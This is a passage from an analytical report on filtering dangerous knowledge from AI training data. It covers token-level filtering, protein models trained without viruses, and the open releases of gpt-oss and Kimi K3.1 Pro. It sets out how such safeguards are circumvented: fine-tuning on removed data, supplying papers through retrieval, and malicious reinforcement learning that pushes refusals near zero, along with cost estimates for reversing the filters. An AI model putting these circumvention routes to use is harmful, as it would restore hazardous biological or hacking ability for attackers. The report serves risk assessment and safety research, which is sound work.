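An attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt, without changing the weights. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the marked papers and had another language model write a question about each. They gave every model the questions twice, first without the abstract and then with it.

The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts but came close to the unfiltered model when given them. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use a scientific text, which models learn from the rest of the training data. A search tool could supply the same kind of text automatically, so an outside developer can get around much of the filter by connecting a filtered model to a library of papers, without changing the weights.

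The test made this fairly easy, because each abstract contained the answer to its question and the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Combining dozens of papers that partly contradict each other, or noticing which step a published method leaves out, is much harder, and a model with no background in the subject may do badly at it. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with the same search tool could find the papers without any model. The danger is greatest where the model does something with the papers that the person could not.

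Circuit breaking did better here. It disrupts the model's processing of the topic wherever the information comes from, so circuit-broken models gave poor answers even when given the abstract. A model with both safeguards lacked the facts and also used them poorly when they were supplied. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

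Using both safeguards therefore makes more sense for a hosted model than for a published one. A company that hosts a model can refuse to fine-tune it on dangerous papers, so an attacker can only use prompts. Someone who has a published model's weights can also fine-tune it.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the marked papers with wrong facts and mixed these versions into the second stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and on several tests the models scored higher on the dangerous subjects than before. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary, which helped them guess answers.

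### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents has to discard a long article on farming because of two sentences about food poisoning, and it may keep a document with too little relevant text to trigger it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant words. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Models of this size are too small to show much dangerous knowledge, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology.

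The researchers first had to label individual tokens, and there were too many for experts to label by hand. They found internal features of an existing model that respond to medical content and used them to mark the medical words in a sample of text. They then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" has different meanings in a hospital report and a computer manual.

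The researchers handled the marked tokens in two ways. *Loss masking* leaves the medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* replaces them with a blank marker. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, both methods preserved more knowledge of biology than deleting documents did.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by estimating how little computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Matching their largest filtered model took about one 7,000th of the computing when they had removed tokens, and about one 30th when they had deleted documents. The gap grew with every increase in model size. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Some of their longer answers read well but were false, such as one that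 said dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease. Others repeated a single word over and over.

Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens about a subject from the training data doesn't stop a model from learning to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, their token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model learned much less well and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy for the token-filtered model to learn because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why their filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

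Document filtering looks less promising when the models are attacked. Rathi and Radford compared their models with a common unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on a topic towards random values. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a much wider gap for document filtering. The difference may come from what each team measured, since a model can pick up the style and vocabulary of medical writing long before it can answer hard questions.

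Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the missing knowledge even harder to restore by training the model to be worse at the subject. They deleted medical documents as before, but after every 50 normal training steps they added one that trained the model to predict some of the deleted documents badly. At about a billion parameters, the model trained only with filtering caught up with an unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens of medical text, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. That is still only 0.01 per cent of the tokens in its original training, and Glarou and Jaggi report that their attacks eventually overcame every method they tested.

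### What larger models might change

In these small models, filtering reduces the unwanted ability more as models grow, because an unfiltered model gains so much from the extra size. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, as the models became nine times larger. Training on each token takes more compute in a larger model, so the attacker still needs more compute, but not more data. Suppression did better, and its advantage over filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times over the same range. Nobody knows whether that continues in models hundreds of times larger.

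Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering could shrink again beyond some model size. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool finds. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are a weak test of this. Even the unfiltered one scored 43 per cent on the repaired exam, while Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open model of similar size, scored 65. The researchers had not trained their models to reason at length, hold a conversation or use tools. Multiple-choice questions also measure recall of facts better than the ability to help with a laboratory project.

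Training data is also harder to filter for more advanced models. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company building the most advanced model has no stronger model to do this. Rathi and Radford also added errors to the labels deliberately, and even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more, but the model then loses more of the neighbouring science. O'Brien and colleagues worked with English text, whereas the largest models learn from dozens of languages. A filter that removes a paper in English but misses its translation may achieve little.

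A company could settle much of this by training one large model twice, with and without the filter, and publishing the comparison. That would be very expensive, since the second model would exist only for the experiment. By August 2025, several companies had said that they filter their training data for safety, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or what effect this had.

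## Protein models trained without viruses

Many AI models used in biology are small enough that researchers can train them with and without a filter and compare the results. Maiwald and colleagues published such a comparison in October 2026, using models trained on proteins instead of text. Leaving viruses out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Restoring what the filter had removed cost less than $80.

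### How protein models work

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter, so they can store a protein as a line of text. To train a *protein language model*, developers hide some of the letters in millions of these lines and have the model predict them from the rest. The model learns a good deal of biology this way, such as which amino acids can replace one another and which distant parts of a chain touch when it folds.

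Biologists use these models to estimate whether a mutation will stop a protein from working, and some models can also propose new proteins. Researchers used EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58 per cent similar to that of its closest known relative. A *genomic language model* does the same kind of work on DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about 9.3 trillion letters, and it can write sequences as long as a yeast chromosome.

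### Why developers publish the weights and filter the data

Developers usually publish the weights of these models, mainly so that other scientists can adapt them. EvolutionaryScale says that sharing research and code speeds up progress and helps people understand and reduce the risks. It gives the example of BioNTech and InstaDeep, which fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on coronavirus proteins. Their version flagged all 16 COVID variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. EvolutionaryScale released the weights of ESM3-open, an ESM3 model with 1.4 billion parameters, but kept the largest version, with 98 billion, closed.

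*Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viruses, notes that the AlphaFold 3 web server won't predict the structures of certain viral proteins. A developer can't enforce such a rule once a model's weights are public, so filtering the training data is the obvious alternative.

According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related data from ESM3-open's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered harmful keywords out of the part of the model that handles protein function. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training Evo 2 without any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, and they published the weights, code and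 filtered training data.

Brixi and colleagues checked that the exclusion had worked in Evo 2. The model's predictions about human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when the team tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. They also warned that further training might undo the exclusion. Brian Hie, one of Evo's developers, told The New York Times (2026) that they "just wanted to be extra careful", and an outside researcher quoted in the same article pointed out that developers get no guidance on what to leave out. Some developers leave out nothing, and *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* presents models trained partly on human pathogens, justifying this on the grounds that the models analyse sequences and don't write new ones.

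### Five sizes of model, with and without viruses

Neither Evo 2 nor ESM3-open comes with an unfiltered twin that anyone can download, so outsiders can't measure exactly what filtering took away. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own pairs. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and a public collection of about 49.5 million proteins. They made four filtered versions of the collection, each removing everything that the next one removed and more:

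| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The researchers tested the models on three tasks. In the first, each model predicted hidden amino acids in proteins it had not seen. In the second, it ranked mutations by how much they would damage a protein, and the researchers compared its ranking with results from 217 laboratory experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. In the third, it predicted which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein, and the researchers counted only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain.

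The next table shows how much worse the models did on viral proteins when trained without any. The first measure is prediction error in nats. The second is a correlation, where 1 means the model ranked the mutations exactly as the experiments did.

| Parameters | Increase in error on hidden amino acids | Change in correlation on mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
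| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 nats means the largest filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 16 per cent less probability than its unfiltered twin. The changes on the mutation task were statistically significant only for the two largest models. Contact prediction followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 at 3 billion.

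As with Rathi and Radford's language models, filtering reduced the larger models' capability more because they would otherwise have been more capable. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones gained 0.196 in correlation on viral mutations, while the filtered ones gained 0.071, a little over a third as much. On non-viral mutations, the filtered models gained 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones. Filtering changed the error on hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats, and it slightly improved the two largest models' predictions of contacts in those proteins.

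Filtering affected some virus families much more than others. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the measured increase in error in the largest model, and were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best. On the mutation task, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had any effect. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. A developer who reported only the average would therefore mislead readers about how much protection the filter provides against a particular pathogen.

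This unevenness may partly reflect the choice of ESM-2, which is weaker on viruses than some other protein models. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM models treat viral proteins as unusual even when the training data includes some, because proteins from cells so heavily outnumber them. Filtering might have a larger effect in a model that starts out better at viruses, or with longer training. Maiwald and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps, less than a third as long as the original ESM-2, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when they stopped. They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

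### The cost of reversing the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Recovering the 3-billion-parameter model's performance on hidden amino acids took the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The range is wide because the researchers tested that model at only four points during fine-tuning.

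They converted this into money using the H100, a common data-centre chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. They assumed that fine-tuning would use 34 per cent of that speed:

989 trillion × 0.34 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.21 exaFLOPs an hour

At that rate, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs take one chip about 12 to 20 hours. At $4 an hour, that costs $47 to $79 (the researchers used unrounded figures), close to the roughly $50 cost of the attack on the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*. Recovering performance on the mutation task cost less, about $16 to $23 for the largest model.

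The original training of the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for every token. Reversing the filter therefore took less than 0.5 per cent as much computing.

The cost of recovery rises with model size, from a few cents for models of up to 35 million parameters to about $15 at 650 million. This is partly because each token takes more computing in a larger model, about four times as much at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Larger models also needed more tokens. They learned faster from each one, but not fast enough to make up for how much further behind filtering had left them. Maiwald and colleagues note that this is contrary to what Rathi and Radford found in language models, so it may not hold for every kind of model.

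Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but a rough extrapolation indicates that a company or a government could easily pay it, though it might deter an individual. The cost rose roughly in proportion to size between their two largest models, and faster between smaller ones. For a model as large as the biggest ESM3, recovery would cost about $2,600 if the cost grew in proportion to size and about $84,000 if it grew with the square of size.

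Fine-tuning the models to recover their performance on viral proteins made them slightly worse at other proteins. At 650 million parameters, error on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This was a larger change than filtering had caused, but less than a tenth of the gap in viral-protein error that fine-tuning closed. The loss would matter little to an attacker, who could keep an unaltered copy of the model for other work.

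Scientists also fine-tune models on viral proteins for legitimate purposes. BioNTech and InstaDeep did so to find dangerous COVID variants, and vaccine designers have similar reasons to do it. Once the weights are public, a developer can't allow this work while preventing others from fine-tuning the model for misuse.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, had already tried to restore what the developers of Evo 2 left out by fine-tuning a version of the model on genomes from viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They withheld some of their methods and all of their code for safety reasons.

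They first measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next letter. DNA has four letters, so a model that gave each letter equal odds would score about 4. On 12 human-infecting viruses held back from fine-tuning, the original model had a median score of 3.83, the control 3.73 and the model fine-tuned on human viruses 3.55. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The model fine-tuned on human viruses scored much lower, 2.16, on the viruses used for its fine-tuning, but a model can do well on those partly by memorising them.

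The second test used the virus that causes COVID, which none of the models had been trained on. The models had to pick out mutations that help the virus escape antibodies, and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model and the control did no better than chance. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, well below the 0.8 scored by an existing tool built for this purpose.

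Black and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning restored a little predictive ability, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that fine-tuning can circumvent data exclusion. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned. They also tested only prediction, although the developers of Evo 2 had worried about people using it to design viruses. However, limited computing power forced them to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could take in at once, which may have lowered its performance. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also tested the filtering of genomic models and concluded that current practices may not be very effective. The comparison by Maiwald and colleagues is stronger evidence because it includes the unfiltered models.

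### Restricting the data

If computing costs so little, a filter on an open model protects only against people who lack the removed data or the skill to use it. For the proteins in these experiments, the data is easy to get because most of it is in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore did not include the cost of finding it in their estimate.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as genetic sequences. Level 4, the highest, covers data that could teach a model what makes a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than its natural form. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting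 data may do more than restricting computing or code, because those are now widely available, while biological data is still costly to produce and takes expertise.

The controls become stricter at each level. At level 1, the holder of the data would manage access and log its use. At the top levels, approved researchers would bring their code to a secure computing facility and take away only checked results. They could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. An independent board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as scientists with government funding. Bloomfield and colleagues want these restrictions lifted for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when scientists need to share data quickly.

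Like deployment-level controls, these rules would restrict access, but to data instead of a model. They could also make open models safer, because filtering is much harder to reverse if an attacker can't get the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. When they removed only certain virus families, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models had relied on data from each family instead of inferring it from the others. The protection was incomplete, because further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins restored part of the filtered model's ability to predict viral mutations.

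Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave give models dangerous abilities that sequences alone don't. They acknowledge that this needs testing, since some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If sequences are enough to produce those abilities, most of the relevant data is already public and their proposal comes too late. Restrictions also do little about governments that produce their own data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on how to govern these models, points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on a state's private data can do.

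### Skill

Someone who has the data still needs to know how to fine-tune a model, choose the right tool and interpret its output. General AI agents could supply some of that skill. RAND, an American research organisation, has tested seven advanced agents on choosing biological tools and studied how they handled two of the tools, including ESM3. RAND notes that few assessments of this kind have been done.

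The tests in these studies measure how well a model predicts proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to the risk of a real attack. A person with a fully restored model would have better predictions about viruses, but would still have to make a virus in the laboratory and test whether it worked.

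## Two open releases, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, repair or withdraw the copies people have made, or ban anyone from using them. The UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss as permanent but also lists good reasons to publish. Users can keep their data to themselves and adapt the model to their work, no provider can change or discontinue it, and some safety research requires the weights.

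A developer that wants these benefits has to estimate in advance how much harm strangers could do with the model. OpenAI did this in August 2025 by attacking its own model before releasing it. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed hacking material from a model's training in 2026 and measured the effect.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion of them for each token, and it fits on a single data-centre chip. Developers had usually assessed open models by how often they refused harmful requests, but those results no longer apply once someone modifies the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a procedure they call *malicious fine-tuning*.

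They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can gather specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the one who attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models with $50 of fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. That would cost about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, so the imagined attacker could spend a good part of that amount.

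The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general scientific ability held up. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

The researchers trained the biology version to use a web browser because browsing had greatly improved earlier models' scores. They also trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes. They gave the hacking version a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. They blocked websites that carried the solutions.

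They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below *High* capability. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in biology when it can meaningfully help novices make a known biological threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get from the public version through jailbreaks or harmless-looking partial questions.

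In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down, but did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, it came within 3 percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges. Neither model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints.

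### The release rule and its weak points

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that even the worst-case model stayed below High and added little to what people could already do with other open models. Other developers could adopt the same rule by attacking their own model with the best methods they have, and releasing it only if the result is below a fixed level of danger and close to what is already available.

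Outsiders can't check how OpenAI applied the fixed level. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology internally, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. The thresholds mattered a good deal because o3 had already passed the expert level on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and the fourth, on mistakes in protocols, was the main one keeping such models below High. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

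The comparison with other open models has a different problem, because the standard keeps rising. SecureBio had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek R1, its strongest open competitor at the time. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and when OpenAI repeated the comparison, it found that they had largely caught up. If every developer compares its model with the latest open release, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total risk grows without limit. This makes a published threshold even more important. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

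The worst-case test also left out the obvious attack of training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had removed hazardous material on biological and other weapons from the training data, and had roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues did not try putting the filtered documents back, although O'Brien and colleagues restored much of their own models' lost knowledge by training them on similar text. As indirect evidence, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full biology datasets. The two did about equally well in biology, so the researchers suggest that extra biology text might not give an attacker quick gains. But a model can learn most of a subject from half the usual material, and the comparison doesn't show what it would learn from documents it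 had never seen.

The test also did not cover a richer actor who improves the model for honest reasons. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then build on those weights.

### Kimi K3 before and after the hacking data came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work, which left its lack of ability as the main protection.

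That protection was still considerable. ExploitBench, one of the tests, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets from triggering a crash towards *arbitrary code execution*, or running code of the attacker's choice on the target. K3 scored 32 per cent and never achieved arbitrary code execution. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the strongest US models averaged 76 per cent and achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks. The evaluators had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so these figures compare ability, not what the public could get.

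K3 also attacked a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 on its own machines. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes K3 as particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting published techniques. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was weaker at hacking than at coding because of how it was trained. A US official alleges that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's filters exclude advanced attacks from those outputs.

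The successor, K3.1 Pro, was released on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training after the initial stage. As that training increased, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security content in the general data of an intermediate training stage and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding material.

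To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with the software's usual protections switched on, and gets three attempts at arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for all three versions. The odds in the last column are calculated from these scores.

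| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Odds of solving a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.5 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 4.3 to 1 |

Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, leaving 47.7. Percentage points understate the effect somewhat, because a score near 100 has little room to rise. CAISI's scale for hacking ability avoids this problem by using the odds of solving a task and counting every tenfold increase in those odds equally. On a scale like this, the filter removed about 27 per cent of the gain.

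Moonshot released the two models 99 days apart. If it made steady progress in that time, the filter set its model back by two to four weeks, depending on the measure.

An attacker could also make up some of the loss by trying more often. If attempts were independent, the released model would need five attempts to match the unfiltered one's results in three. The true number is probably higher, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. But retrying is easy and safe for someone practising on a private copy of the target software.

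These are Moonshot's own figures, and outsiders can test only the released model, not the unfiltered version. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the released model the highest score of any open-weight model on its hacking tests, and the model refused nothing on safety grounds.

### Moonshot's reason for releasing it

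Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company reported that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The filter presumably makes the model less useful for that work too.

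Remaining less capable than closed models is a weaker condition than OpenAI's. Filters and monitoring keep attackers from freely using everything closed models are capable of, but anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can use all of its capabilities freely. To find out what the release added for attackers, Moonshot would have to compare it mainly with other open models.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's test. The released K3.1 Pro solved fewer and the unfiltered version solved more, so filtering may have kept Moonshot from setting a new high for open models. However, the ranking by Artificial Analysis suggests that Moonshot still set a new high with the released model.

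### Why the filter removed so little

To take over a program through a flaw, a hacker has to read unfamiliar code closely, work out how it behaves on input its programmers never expected, write a small program that takes advantage of this, and correct that program each time it fails. Programmers do nearly all of this when they find and repair ordinary bugs. An AI developer can remove lessons about particular attacks, and practice at them, from a model's training, but a model without the other skills would be bad at software. K3.1 Pro is good evidence that the two sets of skills are hard to separate, since it gained 47.7 points from training that supposedly contained no security material. Part of the gain could have other explanations. The filter may have missed some documents. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its initial training presumably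 survived, and better coding skills would have helped the new model use it.

A comparison with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, supports the same conclusion. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, then delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. Moonshot's score table, reproduced in IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts GLM-5.3 at 57.1 per cent on the exploit test. K3.1 Pro, with its hacking material removed, solved 81.0 per cent. It also scored far higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general work at a computer terminal, with 65.7 against 41.8. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but GLM-5.3's security training evidently did not make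 up for its weaker general skills.

OpenAI had also seen hacking ability depend on general skills when it trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges. The training improved the model by no more than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues examined the failed attempts and found mostly general faults. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Hacking practice added little while the model lacked those general skills, and a model that already had them lost little of its hacking ability when hacking material was removed.

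Biology is different, at least in the small models tested. O'Brien and colleagues removed many facts about dangerous viruses with almost no loss of other abilities, since a model can write, program and do arithmetic without those facts.

### Can a model work out what it was not taught?

A sufficiently capable model may be able to work out even specialist facts it has never read. It could try to derive a dangerous method from ordinary science and engineering, helped by traces in news reports, fiction and related research. The user might describe the desired result in neutral technical terms, without naming a weapon. If this argument is right, the model would be using the same reasoning that makes it useful for everything else, so a developer could prevent this only by removing whole sciences from the model's knowledge or by making it worse at solving problems.

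The argument depends on models being able to invent methods as well as recall them, which is much harder to doubt now than it was a few years ago. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK institute built with good protections and no planted route for the attacker. Given only a goal, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run by the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

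Some of the test's conditions helped the models. The evaluators had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting point than intended. The models' training data was also unfiltered, so they could have combined attacks described in that data with ones they worked out. A stricter test of reconstruction would repeat the exercise with a model trained on filtered data.

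Hacking suits reconstruction because a model can check its guesses. A failed exploit usually produces an error or a crash within seconds, and the model can try again. With a virus, telling a wrong idea from a right one may take weeks of laboratory work. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models also seem to have inferred little about the virus families missing from their data, though those models were small and could not reason in words. So as models improve, filtering should lose its value sooner in hacking than in biology, and sooner in the parts of biology that follow from general principles than in those that rest on measurements.

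### Could fine-tuning restore the lost skill?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to restore what K3.1 Pro lost. Moonshot could run the cleanest test, because it has the unfiltered version to compare with. It would fine-tune the released model on the removed material until the model solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, then report how much computing that took. Outsiders can fine-tune the model too, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that the licence expressly allows it.

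A rough estimate is possible. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 305 million tokens. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion of them for each token:

6 × 104 billion × 305 million ≈ 190 exaFLOPs

This would cost about $630 at the speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, but the real bill would be larger. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, which would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before training began. Learning to write exploits also requires long practice attempts, which use far more computing than reading the same amount of text. These costs would stop a hobbyist with a home computer but not a group that can rent part of a data centre.

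Such a group might not bother. The unfiltered version scores only 9.5 points higher, and an attacker can make up some of that difference by making extra attempts or using DeepSeek's model. Tamper resistance adds little protection when a filter has removed so little capability.

### What Tencent and Alibaba did

Like Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba limited what they released. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Alibaba announced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although Qwen had been one of the most downloaded families of open models. These decisions came after the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of AI tools for attacking critical systems, and after the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against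 organisations in 14 countries.

Tencent chose a capability-level control like Moonshot's. Ding and Anderson give no scores for Hy4 with and without the change, so it is hard to tell whether Tencent removed more than Moonshot did. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material strikes a good but imperfect balance between cost and effect. That seems fair as long as nobody assumes that removing the material also removes the ability.

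Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship model, so deployment-level controls can work on it. The company may also have had commercial reasons, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to it. Withholding the weights protects against far more than a 9.5-point reduction would, but people who wanted to run the model privately can't.

### How long closed models stay ahead

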